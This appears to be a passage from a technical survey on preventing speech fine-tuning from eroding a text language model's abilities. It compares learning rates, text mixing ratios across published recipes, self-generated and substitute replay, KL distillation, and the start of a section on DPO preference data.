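
y = Wx + (α/r) BAx

where W holds the original weights, A and B are the added matrices, r is their rank and α is a scaling factor. Lowering α after training reduces the influence of the added matrices. Hsiao and colleagues lowered it from 16 to 15 and 14, a reduction of at most an eighth, and say that their computing budget kept them from trying more values. A lower α also does nothing to the embeddings, the output layer and the last five self-attention layers, which training changed directly.

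So the results don't establish that replay beats well-tuned merging, but they give some reason to doubt that heavier merging would have produced a good speech model. After replay, moving a tenth of the weight to earlier checkpoints improved every written score by one to four points but cut speech-to-speech accuracy on LLaMA Questions from 28.7% to 16.7%. Moving more weight would probably have lowered speech accuracy further. Lowering α to 14 after replay left scores level or slightly higher on every test except speech-to-speech Web Questions. Many of these changes are too small to mean much. The rise from 66.3% to 68.7% on written LLaMA Questions, for instance, amounts to seven questions out of 300.

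### Would a lower learning rate have done as well?

Hsiao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 in both runs. Lin, Wang and colleagues argue in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that rates of about this size cause much of the forgetting that researchers blame on fine-tuning itself. They trained three text models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on medical calculations. At a rate of 0.000001, the models averaged 53.4% on the medical task and 69.2% on a set of general tests. At 0.000005, the medical average rose to 55.8%, but the general average fell to 38.1%.

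Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to use software tools. A lower learning rate and a smaller batch reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points, but they also reduced the loss of earlier ability by 9.27 points. Their experiments with successive tasks are even closer to the speech case. After training on science questions and then on tool use, the model forgot much of the science under one group of settings, but kept nearly all of it when the tool-use stage had a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Neither run used replay.

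This objection is serious because a gentler recipe might have caused far less forgetting, leaving less for replay to prevent. Hsiao and colleagues used the same learning rate with and without replay, so they did show that replay helped at that rate. Their batches were already too small to reduce further, but they did not test a lower learning rate.

There are reasons to think that it would help less in speech than in text. Lin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the rise in loss on general text when a model improves by a fixed amount Δ on the new task:

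rise in general loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here λ is the size of each training step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so the bound cannot guarantee zero forgetting. In a related result, the largest safe step is proportional to ε/√h, where ε is the amount of forgetting one will accept and h is the average number of tokens per example to which the model gives a low probability. The safe step is therefore 10 times smaller when h is 100 times larger.

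In the medical data, most tokens were easy from the start, with median probabilities close to 1. A newly added speech token has no such advantage. At the beginning of the synthesis stage, the model had never produced one, and the responses were full of them. The formula therefore predicts that this stage needs an especially small step, which fits Hsiao and colleagues' finding that it did the most damage. (The derivation rests on simplifying assumptions, and tokens become easier as training proceeds, so the formula can't supply an actual learning rate.)

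A very low learning rate also makes training take longer. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small English models to reach a fixed loss on Spanish. Lowering the rate reduced forgetting with diminishing returns, and once the rate was low enough, halving it again doubled the number of steps. If that held for Hsiao and colleagues' model, a tenfold lower rate would stretch their five days of training to about fifty. In the Spanish experiments, replay prevented most of the forgetting caused by a high rate, so the models could train quickly. These models had only about 6 million parameters, but learning a new language from text is arguably more like learning speech tokens than learning medical calculations is.

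At the lower of their two learning rates, Lin and colleagues' LoRA models scored only 18% on the medical task, against 53% with full fine-tuning. A single low learning rate might therefore protect a speech model's fully fine-tuned layers but leave its LoRA matrices almost untrained, so each part may need its own rate. Joshi and colleagues did not test LoRA.

Tuning does not always work in text either. On questions from an American bar examination, the best compromise that Joshi and colleagues found for ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 points of earlier ability. When they limited the loss to 3 points, the gain fell to 7.3. The closest evidence from speech is also mixed. Wang and colleagues used lower learning rates in the layers most important for text, but this recovered only part of what their 8B model had lost. That model also had no new speech tokens to learn.

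## What a mixing ratio measures and which ratios have worked

Most published mixing ratios have to be converted to the same unit before they can be compared. Text made up 15% of the draws in Peng and colleagues' recipe for VoiceTextBlender, and 0.5% of the examples in Hsiao and colleagues' recipe. If VoiceTextBlender's training program worked as its published settings suggest, text was only about 4% of its examples. That is about eight times Hsiao and colleagues' share, not thirty times.

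### Draws, examples, tokens and loss

Suppose that a training program fills each GPU's batch with either text or speech, and picks text with probability p. Over a long run, p is the text share counted in draws. Let bₜ and bₛ be the number of examples in a text batch and in a speech batch. Then

text share of examples = p bₜ / (p bₜ + (1 − p) bₛ)

Examples also differ in length. If they contain nₜ and nₛ tokens on average,

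text share of tokens = p bₜ nₜ / (p bₜ nₜ + (1 − p) bₛ nₛ)

Here nₛ includes the speech itself, with each vector or discrete speech token counting as one token. Replacing nₜ and nₛ with the average answer lengths aₜ and aₛ gives the text share of answer tokens, which are usually the only ones that count in the loss.

Text's share of the loss depends on how the training program averages. If the program adds up the loss over all answer tokens on all GPUs, text's share of the loss weight equals its share of the answer tokens. If it averages within each GPU's batch and then across GPUs, every batch counts equally and the text share is p again, however long the conversations are. Developers can also multiply the text loss by a factor w, as the NemotronLabs VoiceChat team did with w = 0.5. With averaging by batch, the text share becomes wp / (wp + 1 − p), so at p = 0.15 this factor would reduce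 it from 15% to about 8%.

Even this weight doesn't measure how strongly the text affects the model, because an example that the model already answers well produces a small gradient. In exact replay, the backbone has already trained on the replayed text, so the gradients from that text should be small at first and grow as speech training starts to damage what the backbone learned. At the same nominal ratio, unfamiliar text would produce larger gradients from the start.

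### VoiceTextBlender in four units

VoiceTextBlender used p = 0.15, with one conversation in a text batch and four examples in a speech batch. The text share of examples is therefore

0.15 × 1 / (0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 4) = 0.042

or about 4%. This assumes that each GPU's batch holds only one type of data, which Peng and colleagues don't state. They used NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit, and NVIDIA's *Lhotse Dataloading*, a page of its current documentation, describes three ways to combine text and audio. The program can alternate between them, choose one at random at each step with fixed weights, or put some of each into every batch. The random choice fits a published probability of 0.15 best. If every batch had instead held four speech examples and one conversation, text would have been 20% of the examples, and the 0.15 would have had no obvious role.

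The evidence from the code is indirect. According to Ecosyste.ms' *nemo_voicetextblender*, an index page that reproduces the project's README, the code is based on an old version of NeMo and requires version 1.22 or later of Lhotse, a data-loading library. Lhotse 1.22 has a sampler that takes whole batches from each source in turn and lets their sizes differ, but Lhotse also has one that merges sources within a batch. The 4% figure is therefore likely but unconfirmed.

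It is also unclear whether each of the 64 GPUs chose between text and speech independently or the program chose once for all of them. The ratio is the same either way, but the training could differ. With independent choices, about ten GPUs held text at any moment, and almost every update mixed text with speech. With a single choice, 15% of updates were pure text and the rest contained none. Text and speech gradients can cancel within a single update, as in the two-weight example, only if the GPUs chose independently.

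Converting to tokens takes some guesswork. The transcription and translation data contain 85,000 hours of audio in 32.8 million examples, or 9.3 seconds each if the hours count every example separately. At one vector per 80 milliseconds, the average recording gives about 117 vectors. Assuming 15 tokens for the instruction and 30 for the answer, a typical speech example has about 162 tokens. Peng and colleagues give no average length for the text conversations, so the table uses two invented lengths. The long conversation has 1,000 tokens, 700 of them in the assistant's turns, and the short one has 300, 200 of them in the assistant's turns.

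| Unit | Text share, long conversations | Text share, short conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Draws | 15% | 15% |
| Examples | 4% | 4% |
| All tokens | 21% | 8% |
| Answer tokens | 51% | 23% |

The same recipe is therefore 4% text or 51% text, depending on what is counted. The figure in the last row is probably a little high, because it is calculated as if every speech example were a transcription, and the answers to the mixed prompts are longer. Text's large share of the answer tokens may help explain why so few text examples protected the model so well, depending on how the program averaged the loss.

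### Ichigo's mixture of 70, 20 and 10

*Ichigo* (Dao, Vu and Ha, 2025) describes a model that takes speech as input and answers in text. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added 512 speech tokens to its vocabulary. Unlike Peng and colleagues, they introduced text only after speech training had damaged the model. The first stage trained the model to predict the speech tokens of about 16,000 hours of speech in eight languages, with no text. The next stage mixed 70% spoken instructions, 20% transcription and 10% text-only prompts.

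These percentages seem to be shares of examples. The mixed stage ran for 7,400 steps with 256 examples per step, or 1.89 million examples in total. Seventy per cent of that is 1.33 million, close to the 1.3 million spoken instructions the team had made. The text-only part would then be about 190,000 prompts.

| Test (%) | Backbone | After the sound-only stage | After the mixed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
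| MMLU | 69.4 | 42.1 | 63.1 |
| GPQA | 30.4 | 28.6 | 28.4 |
| GSM8K | 84.5 | not scored | 76.5 |

The mixed stage recovered about three quarters of the points lost on MMLU. GPQA is not very informative here, because the backbone scored only about five points better than guessing. Dao and colleagues didn't score GSM8K after the sound-only stage because the model's mathematics had deteriorated too much. A short final stage on multi-turn conversations and inaudible speech raised MMLU to 63.8% and left the average of the three tests 8.4% below the backbone's. An earlier version of Ichigo was 29.3% below, and Dao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to mixing text-only data with the speech data.

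That may be right, but the published results can't show how much the 10% of text contributed, because there is no version of the mixed stage without it. The spoken instructions had written answers, so they also gave the model practice in answering questions in writing. The team's text collection also included a multi-turn version of GSM8K and 200,000 other mathematics problems, so the GSM8K score may partly reflect fresh practice on similar questions.

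Dao and colleagues say they chose the mixture through "extensive permutation testing", but they report no scores for other shares of text. Their one published ablation varied the transcription task. When the training included transcription data and used a special token to request transcription, the model scored 48.0% on MMLU. With ordinary written instructions instead of the token, it scored 63.0%. With the token but no transcription data, it scored 51.5%. These appear to be single runs, but 15 points is a large difference for a change in how a speech task is phrased. A developer who saw only the 48.0% score might well have wrongly blamed the text ratio and raised it.

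In the final stage, examples that taught the model to decline inaudible speech made up only 0.5% of the multi-turn data. Dao and colleagues found that a higher share made it decline too often. These examples didn't cover harmful requests, but they show that a narrow behaviour can need far less data than general ability does. A single ratio for "text" doesn't specify how much of each kind of data it includes.

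### Ratios that developers have disclosed

Several recent technical reports give a text share, but mostly for continued pre-training rather than SFT. Here, developers train a finished text model further on a very large amount of text and audio, and the text can serve the same purpose as replay. For example, *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes adding 128 billion tokens of text to 128 billion tokens of audio, partly to preserve the model's text abilities. A share that works at this scale may not suit a few days of fine-tuning.

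Even ratios in tokens are hard to compare, because systems divide an hour of speech into very different numbers of tokens. VoiceTextBlender's encoder produces 45,000 vectors per hour, and Ichigo's tokeniser produces 90,000 tokens. *Step-Audio* (2025) lists 1.1 trillion tokens for about 7.3 million hours of audio, or roughly 150,000 per hour. *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor for editing speech, which uses two tokenisers that together produce about the same number per hour and trains on text and audio in a 1:1 ratio. At VoiceTextBlender's rate, a 1:1 ratio would mean less than a third as much text per hour of speech.

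Padding can also distort the count. Kimi-Audio's developers add blank tokens to the shorter of the audio and text sequences so that both have the same length. *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) reports a weight for each pre-training task rather than token shares: 7 for text alone and 1 each for audio alone, audio to text, and text to audio. Three other tasks, which interleave audio and text, also have weights, so text alone must have less than 70% of the total weight.

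The proportion of text is also hard to interpret without knowing what else the total includes. The main pre-training stage in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) used 0.92 trillion tokens of text and 1.99 trillion of audio, along with images and video. Text makes up 21% of all the tokens but 32% of the text and audio tokens combined.

*StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports using equal amounts of text and speech in the main stage, 800 billion tokens each. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025), a study of pre-training, used 60% text-only tokens. The table lists these ratios alongside the fine-tuning recipes.

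| System | Stage | Text-only share | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiao and colleagues' model | Each fine-tuning stage | about 0.5% | Examples |
| VoiceTextBlender | Joint SFT | 15% | Draws |
| Ichigo | Mixed fine-tuning stage | 10% | Examples, probably |
| Audex | Two joint training stages | 59%, then 69% | Tokens |
| *Step-Audio* | First two pre-training stages | 25%, with images in the total | Tokens, probably |
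| *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* | Pre-training | below 70% | Task weight |
| *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* | Introduction of audio tokens; final pre-training stage | 50% in each | Tokens |
| *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* | Pre-training | 60% | Tokens |
| *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* | Training from a text model | 50% | Tokens, probably |
| *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* | Main pre-training stage | 21%, with images and video in the total | Tokens |
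| *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* | Main pre-training stage | 50% | Tokens |

The text shares in the pre-training rows mostly lie between 20% and 60%. This agreement is weak evidence for that range, since four of the seven rows come from one family of models, and a round 50% may owe more to convention than to testing. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) tested a range of shares in small pre-training runs and settled on 5%. A disclosed ratio satisfied its developers, but half as much text might have worked just as well.

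Some developers credit the timing of the mixing more than the ratio. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) claims that its model matches text-only models of the same size, and gives mixing different kinds of data early in text pre-training as a key reason. Developers who start from a text model that has already been pre-trained can't use this approach.

### A small set of examples can be a large share

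A ratio also leaves open how many different examples the model sees. If training draws E examples in total, a fraction f of them text, from a pool of N distinct text examples, the average number of passes over the pool is

passes = f E / N

If the earlier assumption about batches is right, VoiceTextBlender drew 64 × 100,000 × 0.15 = 960,000 text conversations. Its pool held 94,000, so it went through them about ten times. The same calculation gives nearly nine passes over the mixed prompts made from Alpaca and 0.6 over the transcription and translation data. Peng and colleagues could have kept the same ratio with ten times as many different conversations, each used once, but they did not test whether that would have protected the model better.

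The Ukrainian experiment in *MEUSLI* shows that a small replay pool can be effective, though it replayed speech rather than text. The model had learned its first 28 languages from 7,622 hours of speech, and the Ukrainian data added only 30 hours. The replay pool held 1,000 recordings for each of the first 28 languages.

| WER (%) | Before Ukrainian | Ukrainian only | Ukrainian with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
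| Spanish | 4.09 | 90.34 | 4.82 |
| German | 7.79 | 15.50 | 9.54 |
| French | 7.83 | 68.90 | 7.96 |
| Italian | 3.32 | 39.28 | 5.94 |
| English | 6.34 | 9.02 | 5.20 |
| Danish | 14.65 | 40.02 | 18.67 |
| Polish | 8.68 | 100.6 | 10.95 |
| Czech | 11.32 | 108.0 | 15.21 |
| Mean of these eight | 8.0 | 59.0 | 9.8 |
| Ukrainian | 107 | 16.34 | 17.56 |

WER can exceed 100% when a model adds words that nobody spoke. Replay prevented about 96% of the average rise in errors on the eight old languages, but WER on Ukrainian was 1.2 points higher than without replay. *MEUSLI* reports different averages for the last two columns (54.22 and 10.65) because it includes Ukrainian in them but not in the first column's average. The means above cover the same eight languages in every column.

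*MEUSLI* replayed a thousand recordings per language, or 28,000 in total. If the old recordings averaged ten seconds, there were about 2.7 million of them, so about 1% were replayed. But the new data were small too. Unless the Ukrainian clips averaged less than four seconds, there were fewer than 28,000 of them, so one pass over all the new and replayed recordings would have made replay more than half of the examples. *MEUSLI* doesn't state the share actually used. Hsiao and colleagues' 0.5% was a fraction of the new data. Although *MEUSLI*'s replay pool may have been a similarly small fraction of its old data, the two models could have spent very different proportions of their training on replay.

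*Efficient Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ASR via Singular Value Tuning* (2026) also reports large effects from tiny replay pools, in speech recognisers that learned several languages one after another. Raising the number of stored old examples from 20 to 50 reduced forgetting by a third. But how a model uses replayed examples can matter more than how many it has. With only 20, the paper's own method resulted in 65% to 70% less forgetting than other replay methods with 200.

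None of these pool sizes should be carried over to text. A thousand recordings may cover much of what a system needs to keep transcribing Spanish, because every recording exercises the same skill. Text instructions cover arithmetic, formatting, factual questions and refusals, and practice in one may not necessarily preserve another. Much of the forgetting in *MEUSLI* also presumably happened in the adapter, which text-only prompts never pass through.

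### Choosing a ratio for a new model

Fine-tuning recipes give developers the most useful figures. For a model that listens and answers in text, replaying text data as 4% to 10% of examples is a reasonable starting point. VoiceTextBlender performed close to its backbone in that range while replaying the backbone's own fine-tuning data. Ichigo used other data and recovered much of a severe loss, but was still eight points down on GSM8K after the mixed stage. For a model that also produces speech, the evidence is mixed. Hsiao and colleagues preserved most factual answers with 0.5% of examples. Kong and colleagues found that 56% of tokens was too little in the last joint stage of Audex.

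Different units can't explain a gap that wide. The two teams had different goals, since Kong and colleagues were trying to keep a very strong backbone almost intact and Hsiao and colleagues still lost 20 points on IFEval. They also trained different parts of the model, at different learning rates and on different speech tasks. Each of these differences affects how much speech training erodes what the model learned from text, and so how much text data is needed to counter it. A universal ratio would have to hold across all of them, and Ichigo's transcription token suggests that even a small change in the format of the speech data can matter a great deal.

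Developers therefore need to test a few ratios on their own model, and the comparison can easily mislead them. Suppose a team raises p from 0.15 to 0.30 and keeps the number of steps fixed. The model then trains on 18% fewer speech examples, which alone might explain a worse WER. Training for 21% more steps would keep the amount of speech the same. The team should also avoid changing p and the pool of text at the same time, since it couldn't tell whether the larger share of text or its greater variety caused a difference.

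A ratio can also change unintentionally. If the team moves to GPUs with more memory and raises the speech batch from four examples to eight, p stays at 0.15, but text falls from 4.2% of the examples to 2.2%. Reproducing a recipe requires the batch sizes, the average lengths, the number of distinct examples and the way the program averages the loss, as well as the ratio.

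## Which text to replay

After choosing a ratio, a developer has to decide which text to replay and, most importantly, where the answers should come from. Exact replay reuses the backbone's own training data. Substitute replay uses similar data, such as a public set of instructions with answers. Self-generated replay uses answers that the backbone generates before speech training begins.

Exact replay is rarely possible because companies that release a chat model's weights usually keep its post-training data private. Marek and colleagues note that the pre-training data of most such models is not public either. Exact replay was possible for VoiceTextBlender and Audex, but Hsiao and colleagues had to use a substitute.

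Answers generated by the finished backbone may be a better record of its current behaviour than even the original data, because they reflect every stage of its training. If preference training followed SFT, the model may have learned to avoid some kinds of answers in the SFT data, and replaying those answers could bring the old behaviour back.

### Why the backbone's own answers preserve its behaviour

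Let p₀(y | x) be the probability that the backbone gives answer y to prompt x before speech training, and pθ(y | x) the probability that the new model gives it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the old one:

KL(p₀ ‖ pθ) = Σ p₀(y | x) log [p₀(y | x) / pθ(y | x)]

= E[log p₀(y | x)] + E[−log pθ(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible answers, and E is the average over answers sampled from the backbone. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. The first term doesn't contain θ, so training can't change it. The second term is the ordinary next-token loss on the backbone's answers. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as training on the backbone's samples in the usual way.

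Suppose that the backbone refuses a certain request 95% of the time. Let q be the new model's refusal rate and r the share of refusals among the replayed answers to this request. If we ignore all other differences between answers, the average loss is

−r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = r. For the backbone's own samples r is 0.95, so the loss is lowest if the model goes on refusing at the same rate. A public dataset that refuses the request 60% of the time has its minimum at 0.60, and enough training on it would pull the model down to that rate.

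The public dataset can do harm well before the model's refusal rate falls to 60%. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of refusing is q − r. If speech training has lowered the refusal rate to 80%, the slope is −0.15 for the backbone's samples, so the next step raises the rate. For the public dataset the slope is +0.20, so the next step lowers the rate further.

The result holds only if the developer samples at temperature 1, which leaves the backbone's probabilities unchanged, and keeps every answer. Always picking the most likely token would probably turn the 95% into 100%. The method also preserves faults, so if the backbone complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, the new model learns to do the same.

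Some evidence from speech models suggests that this divergence matters. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) trained many speech versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how far each diverged from the original on written text. The divergence explained about 74% of the variation in average text scores. However, all the tests were multiple-choice, so the result provides little evidence about refusals or conversation.

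### Experiments with self-generated text

Marek and colleagues tested self-generated replay on models of very different sizes, none of them a speech model. The smallest had 2 million parameters and learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the model and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. Training on these samples eliminated forgetting, whereas without them the model completely forgot the earlier tasks. This is an easy case because a model that has mastered such tasks can generate almost perfect training data for them.

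A larger experiment used a model with 205 million parameters, pre-trained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Self-generated text protected the model about as well as the original pre-training text. But most of the other experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer.

Only one study used a model with more than a billion parameters, and it is the most relevant to speech. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. They compared replaying text written by Llama with replaying a substitute, the public pre-training data of OLMo 3, and measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. With a penalty on the KL divergence at each token, both sources almost eliminated forgetting. With the ordinary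 next-token loss, the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model had to learn a new distribution as well as the new task. This resembles the refusal example, where the public dataset pulls the model towards its own refusal rate.

Even better replay data can't fully prevent forgetting when a model has too little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and it then couldn't learn Spanish without losing some English, even with the KL penalty. Some small models in general use have been trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so a small backbone may have less spare capacity for speech than its developers expect.

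To compare self-generated and exact replay directly, a developer needs a model with public training data. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, chose OLMo-1B and fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They made the self-generated text by giving the model only the start-of-document marker and letting it write from there. They also tried the model's own answers to the mathematics problems.

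| Text added to the mathematics data | Mean of four general scores | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.50 | 25.56 | 1.59 |
| None | 23.55 | 11.49 | 29.49 |
| Original pre-training text | 24.73 | 10.69 | 15.09 |
| Model's answers to the same problems | 25.05 | 14.77 | 19.71 |
| Self-generated documents, best amount | 28.24 | 23.19 | 29.34 |

The comparison slightly favors the self-generated documents, because only they are shown at their best amount. But they still did better than the original text when both matched the number of mathematics examples, with a general mean of 27.38 and a GSM8K score of 26.00. Using a tenth as many self-generated documents worked nearly as well as using the best amount.

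These results are only weak evidence that a model's own text is generally better than the text it learned from. BBH accounts for nearly nine tenths of the gap in the general mean, and scores of around 11% on BBH suggest that the model was failing to give answers in a usable form, so most of the advantage may lie in format rather than knowledge. On a group of commonsense tests, the two sources were almost equal, at 46.67 for the original text and 46.96 for the self-generated documents.

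Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, replayed both original and self-generated data while training a model to add Welsh, knowledge of British culture and skill at using a computer terminal. The base model was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters and, unusually, public post-training data. Replay made up 22% of about 116,000 examples: 15,000 from the original instruction data, 8,200 fresh answers by the base model to public chat prompts, and about 2,000 of its reasoning traces. It made up just under 10% of the tokens, because the terminal examples were very long.

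Jupiter-N kept its general abilities. On GSM8K it scored 94.0% against the base model's 93.6%, and on IFBench with reasoning turned off it scored 41.8% against 37.4%. But Drayson did not train a 120B version without replay, so these scores don't isolate the effect of replay. The new data also included 20,000 instruction-following examples translated into Welsh, which may have contributed to the IFBench gain.

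Drayson's two runs on a 4-billion-parameter model are the closest thing to an ablation of self-generated replay. Without it, IFEval fell from 88.7% to 86.1% and GSM8K from 85.8% to 81.7%. With it, IFEval fell only to 88.2%, but GSM8K fell to 81.1%. This would be expected, since the replay prompts were about chat and instruction following and gave little practice in mathematics. However, Drayson also changed other settings between the runs and warns that they are not a controlled experiment.

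### Text-to-text distillation in speech models

The most direct test in a speech model is *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (September 2025). Wang, Li and colleagues used the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they treat as the speech model's backbone, to teach Qwen2.5-Omni (this is not the Wang group that studied parameter importance). Qwen2.5-Omni had already been through speech training, so the method tries to repair forgetting after it has happened, though a developer could use the same data during speech training.

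In text-to-text distillation, teacher and student receive the same written question. In speech-to-text distillation, the student hears a synthetic recording of the question while the teacher still reads it. The loss in both cases is

L = CE(y) + λτ² KL

CE(y) is the next-token loss on an answer y, which comes from either the dataset or the teacher. The KL term compares the two models' next-token probabilities after a temperature τ flattens them, which gives less likely tokens more weight. The researchers set τ to 2 and λ to 0.5. They took 22,456 written and 44,753 spoken examples from OpenOrca, a public instruction dataset, and tested the results on VoiceBench, which has spoken and written versions of the same prompts.

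| Training | Spoken prompts, overall | Spoken IFEval | Written prompts, overall | Written IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.08 | 53.33 | 78.60 | 59.70 |
| Speech, dataset answers | 71.25 | 47.39 | – | – |
| Speech, dataset answers and KL | 74.40 | 53.47 | – | – |
| Speech, teacher's answers | 75.66 | 53.56 | 78.95 | 57.50 |
| Speech, teacher's answers and KL | 75.76 | 55.61 | – | – |
| Speech and text, teacher's answers | 77.19 | 58.40 | 79.86 | 61.60 |

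Training on the dataset's answers to the spoken questions lowered the overall score by almost four points, while training on the teacher's answers to the same questions raised it slightly. Adding written questions then improved both spoken and written performance. It also reversed a small drop in the written IFEval score, which suggests that training on spoken prompts alone does not reliably preserve instruction following in text.

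The gains in text were modest. On written prompts the teacher scored 82.81 overall and 71.15 on IFEval, and the best version closed 30% of the overall gap with the teacher and a sixth of the gap on IFEval. Wang, Li and colleagues didn't try the dataset's own answers to the written questions, or train for longer on speech to match the extra examples. So the text results show that this recipe helped, but not how much of the improvement depended on having the teacher write the answers.

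### Full distributions or sampled answers

A sampled answer gives the model one target token at each position. If the backbone would choose "cannot" with probability 0.7 and "won't" with probability 0.3, each sample contains only one of them, and conveying the proportions takes many samples. A KL penalty supplies both probabilities at once. On text the backbone generated, the two methods have the same average gradient, but the penalty's gradient is less noisy.

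Next-token training and the KL penalty differ more on text that the model didn't write itself. Next-token training teaches the model to imitate that text, whereas the KL penalty uses it only to compare the two models. The speech results fit this account. Adding the KL penalty improved results by 3.15 points with the dataset's answers but by 0.10 with the teacher's. In the 205-million-parameter experiment, too, ordinary training on replay data was only slightly worse than the KL penalty.

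The penalty takes more memory and computation than training on sampled answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the full distributions for a 500-token answer contain 64 million numbers, or 128 megabytes at two bytes each. Ten thousand such answers would need more than a terabyte. Developers therefore usually keep a frozen copy of the backbone in memory and compute its probabilities during training. Sampled answers are ordinary text, which any training program can use and a person can inspect. They are probably the better choice for many teams, if the backbone generated them.

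Either kind of replay can miss mistakes that appear only when the new model writes its own answers. For example, if speech training has taught it to begin by repeating the question, the backbone's answers don't show how to recover, because they never begin that way. In on-policy distillation, the current model writes the answer instead, and the frozen backbone supplies its probabilities at each step. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026) applies this to a text model that has to learn codes for items, which is similar to learning speech tokens. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) uses it for a shopping search model because mixing in ordinary language data had only partly prevented forgetting. According to *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), two recent speech methods, X-OPD and CORD, also use on-policy distillation.

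### Prompts decide what replay protects

The derivation compares the two models only on the prompts that the developer supplies. If the replay data omits a kind of prompt, the loss has no term for it, and the model's behavior on such prompts is protected only through weights shared with other prompts. Having a chat model generate replay text from only a start-of-text token is therefore a doubtful way to protect it. When Marek and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the first three samples were a research article, a history of Cinderella and a Python program. Such text may preserve knowledge, which is what their tests measured, but it contains little conversation.

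The result varies between models. Bansal and Sanghavi gave a reasoning model only the marker, and it produced text in which it often reconsidered what it had written. Replaying this text helped the model keep correcting itself. It wrote "Wait" 4.89 times per answer before fine-tuning on medical questions, 2.37 times after ordinary fine-tuning, and 4.22 times after fine-tuning with replay.

For most chat behaviour, developers will need real user prompts from existing conversations. Marek and colleagues point out that chat models usually learn only from the assistant's turns, so they may not write realistic user prompts. The replay data should also include multi-turn conversations, because a model that answers isolated questions well may still ignore what the user said earlier.

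System prompts, the standing instructions from a chat service's operator, also need their own examples. Pairing the same question with different system prompts would make the model take account of them. Long answers need a generous length limit. If the developer cuts every sample off at 300 tokens, the model gets no practice in sustaining or finishing a longer answer.

Refusals are the easiest behavior to leave out of replay data by accident. Suppose one in a thousand prompts in a public chat collection is harmful, and text replayed from it makes up 4% of the training examples. Then only one training example in 25,000 is a harmful written request. Unless the developer deliberately adds more of these requests, along with harmless ones that look similar, replay might preserve general chat while the model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests.

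### When other people's answers are better

Self-generated replay is a poor choice for tasks the backbone often gets wrong. OLMo-1B solved fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, so its own answers to mathematics problems were mostly wrong. Adding them to the training data cut its final GSM8K score from 29.49% to 19.71%. Similarly, a backbone that handles some harmful requests badly shouldn't supply the replayed answers to them. A carefully checked dataset with refusals to 99% of harmful requests would be better than backbone samples with refusals to 95%.

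Substitute data can also help when speech training does a lot of damage. In the refusal example, the public dataset lowered the refusal rate because the new model still refused 80% of the time. If speech training had lowered the rate to 30%, the same dataset would have raised it towards 60%. This may be why Hsiao and colleagues' substitute worked so well, since their model had lost nearly everything. It may also explain why the OLMo data harmed a Llama model that was only learning Verilog.

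In *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) also replayed text during speech training, but they were pre-training a small Qwen base model. They drew a text-only batch 20% of the time from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. This ordinary next-token replay improved the model's recall of facts, and a KL penalty on the text it predicted during speech training improved it further. A base model has no chat behaviour for web pages to disturb, so the result may not carry over to an instruction-tuned backbone.

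Replaying human-written text may even help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that replaying generic text made small models learn a new domain as well as they would have with up to 1.87 times as much data. In models with 8 billion parameters, replay improved web navigation by 4.5% and answers to questions in Basque by 2%. Nobody seems to have tested whether it also helps with transcription.

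For an instruction-tuned backbone, a sensible default is to collect varied public prompts, have the backbone answer them, and replace only the answers that are wrong or unsafe. If a public dataset has good coverage but its answers differ in style from the backbone's, a KL penalty lets the developer use the dataset without teaching the model to imitate its answers.

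## Replaying preference data

Training on preference pairs needs a different loss from SFT, and usually a separate stage after it. If a developer put both answers from a pair into the SFT mixture, the model would learn to give the worse one too. Including only the better answer would avoid this but lose the comparison between the two.

### The DPO loss

Most speech developers who have published a preference stage use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Older RLHF methods train a separate reward model to score answers and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. DPO learns from the pairs directly. For a prompt x with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, the loss is

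L = −log σ(m)

m = β [log (πθ(y₁ | x) / πref(y₁ | x)) − log (πθ(y₂ | x) / πref(y₂ | x))]

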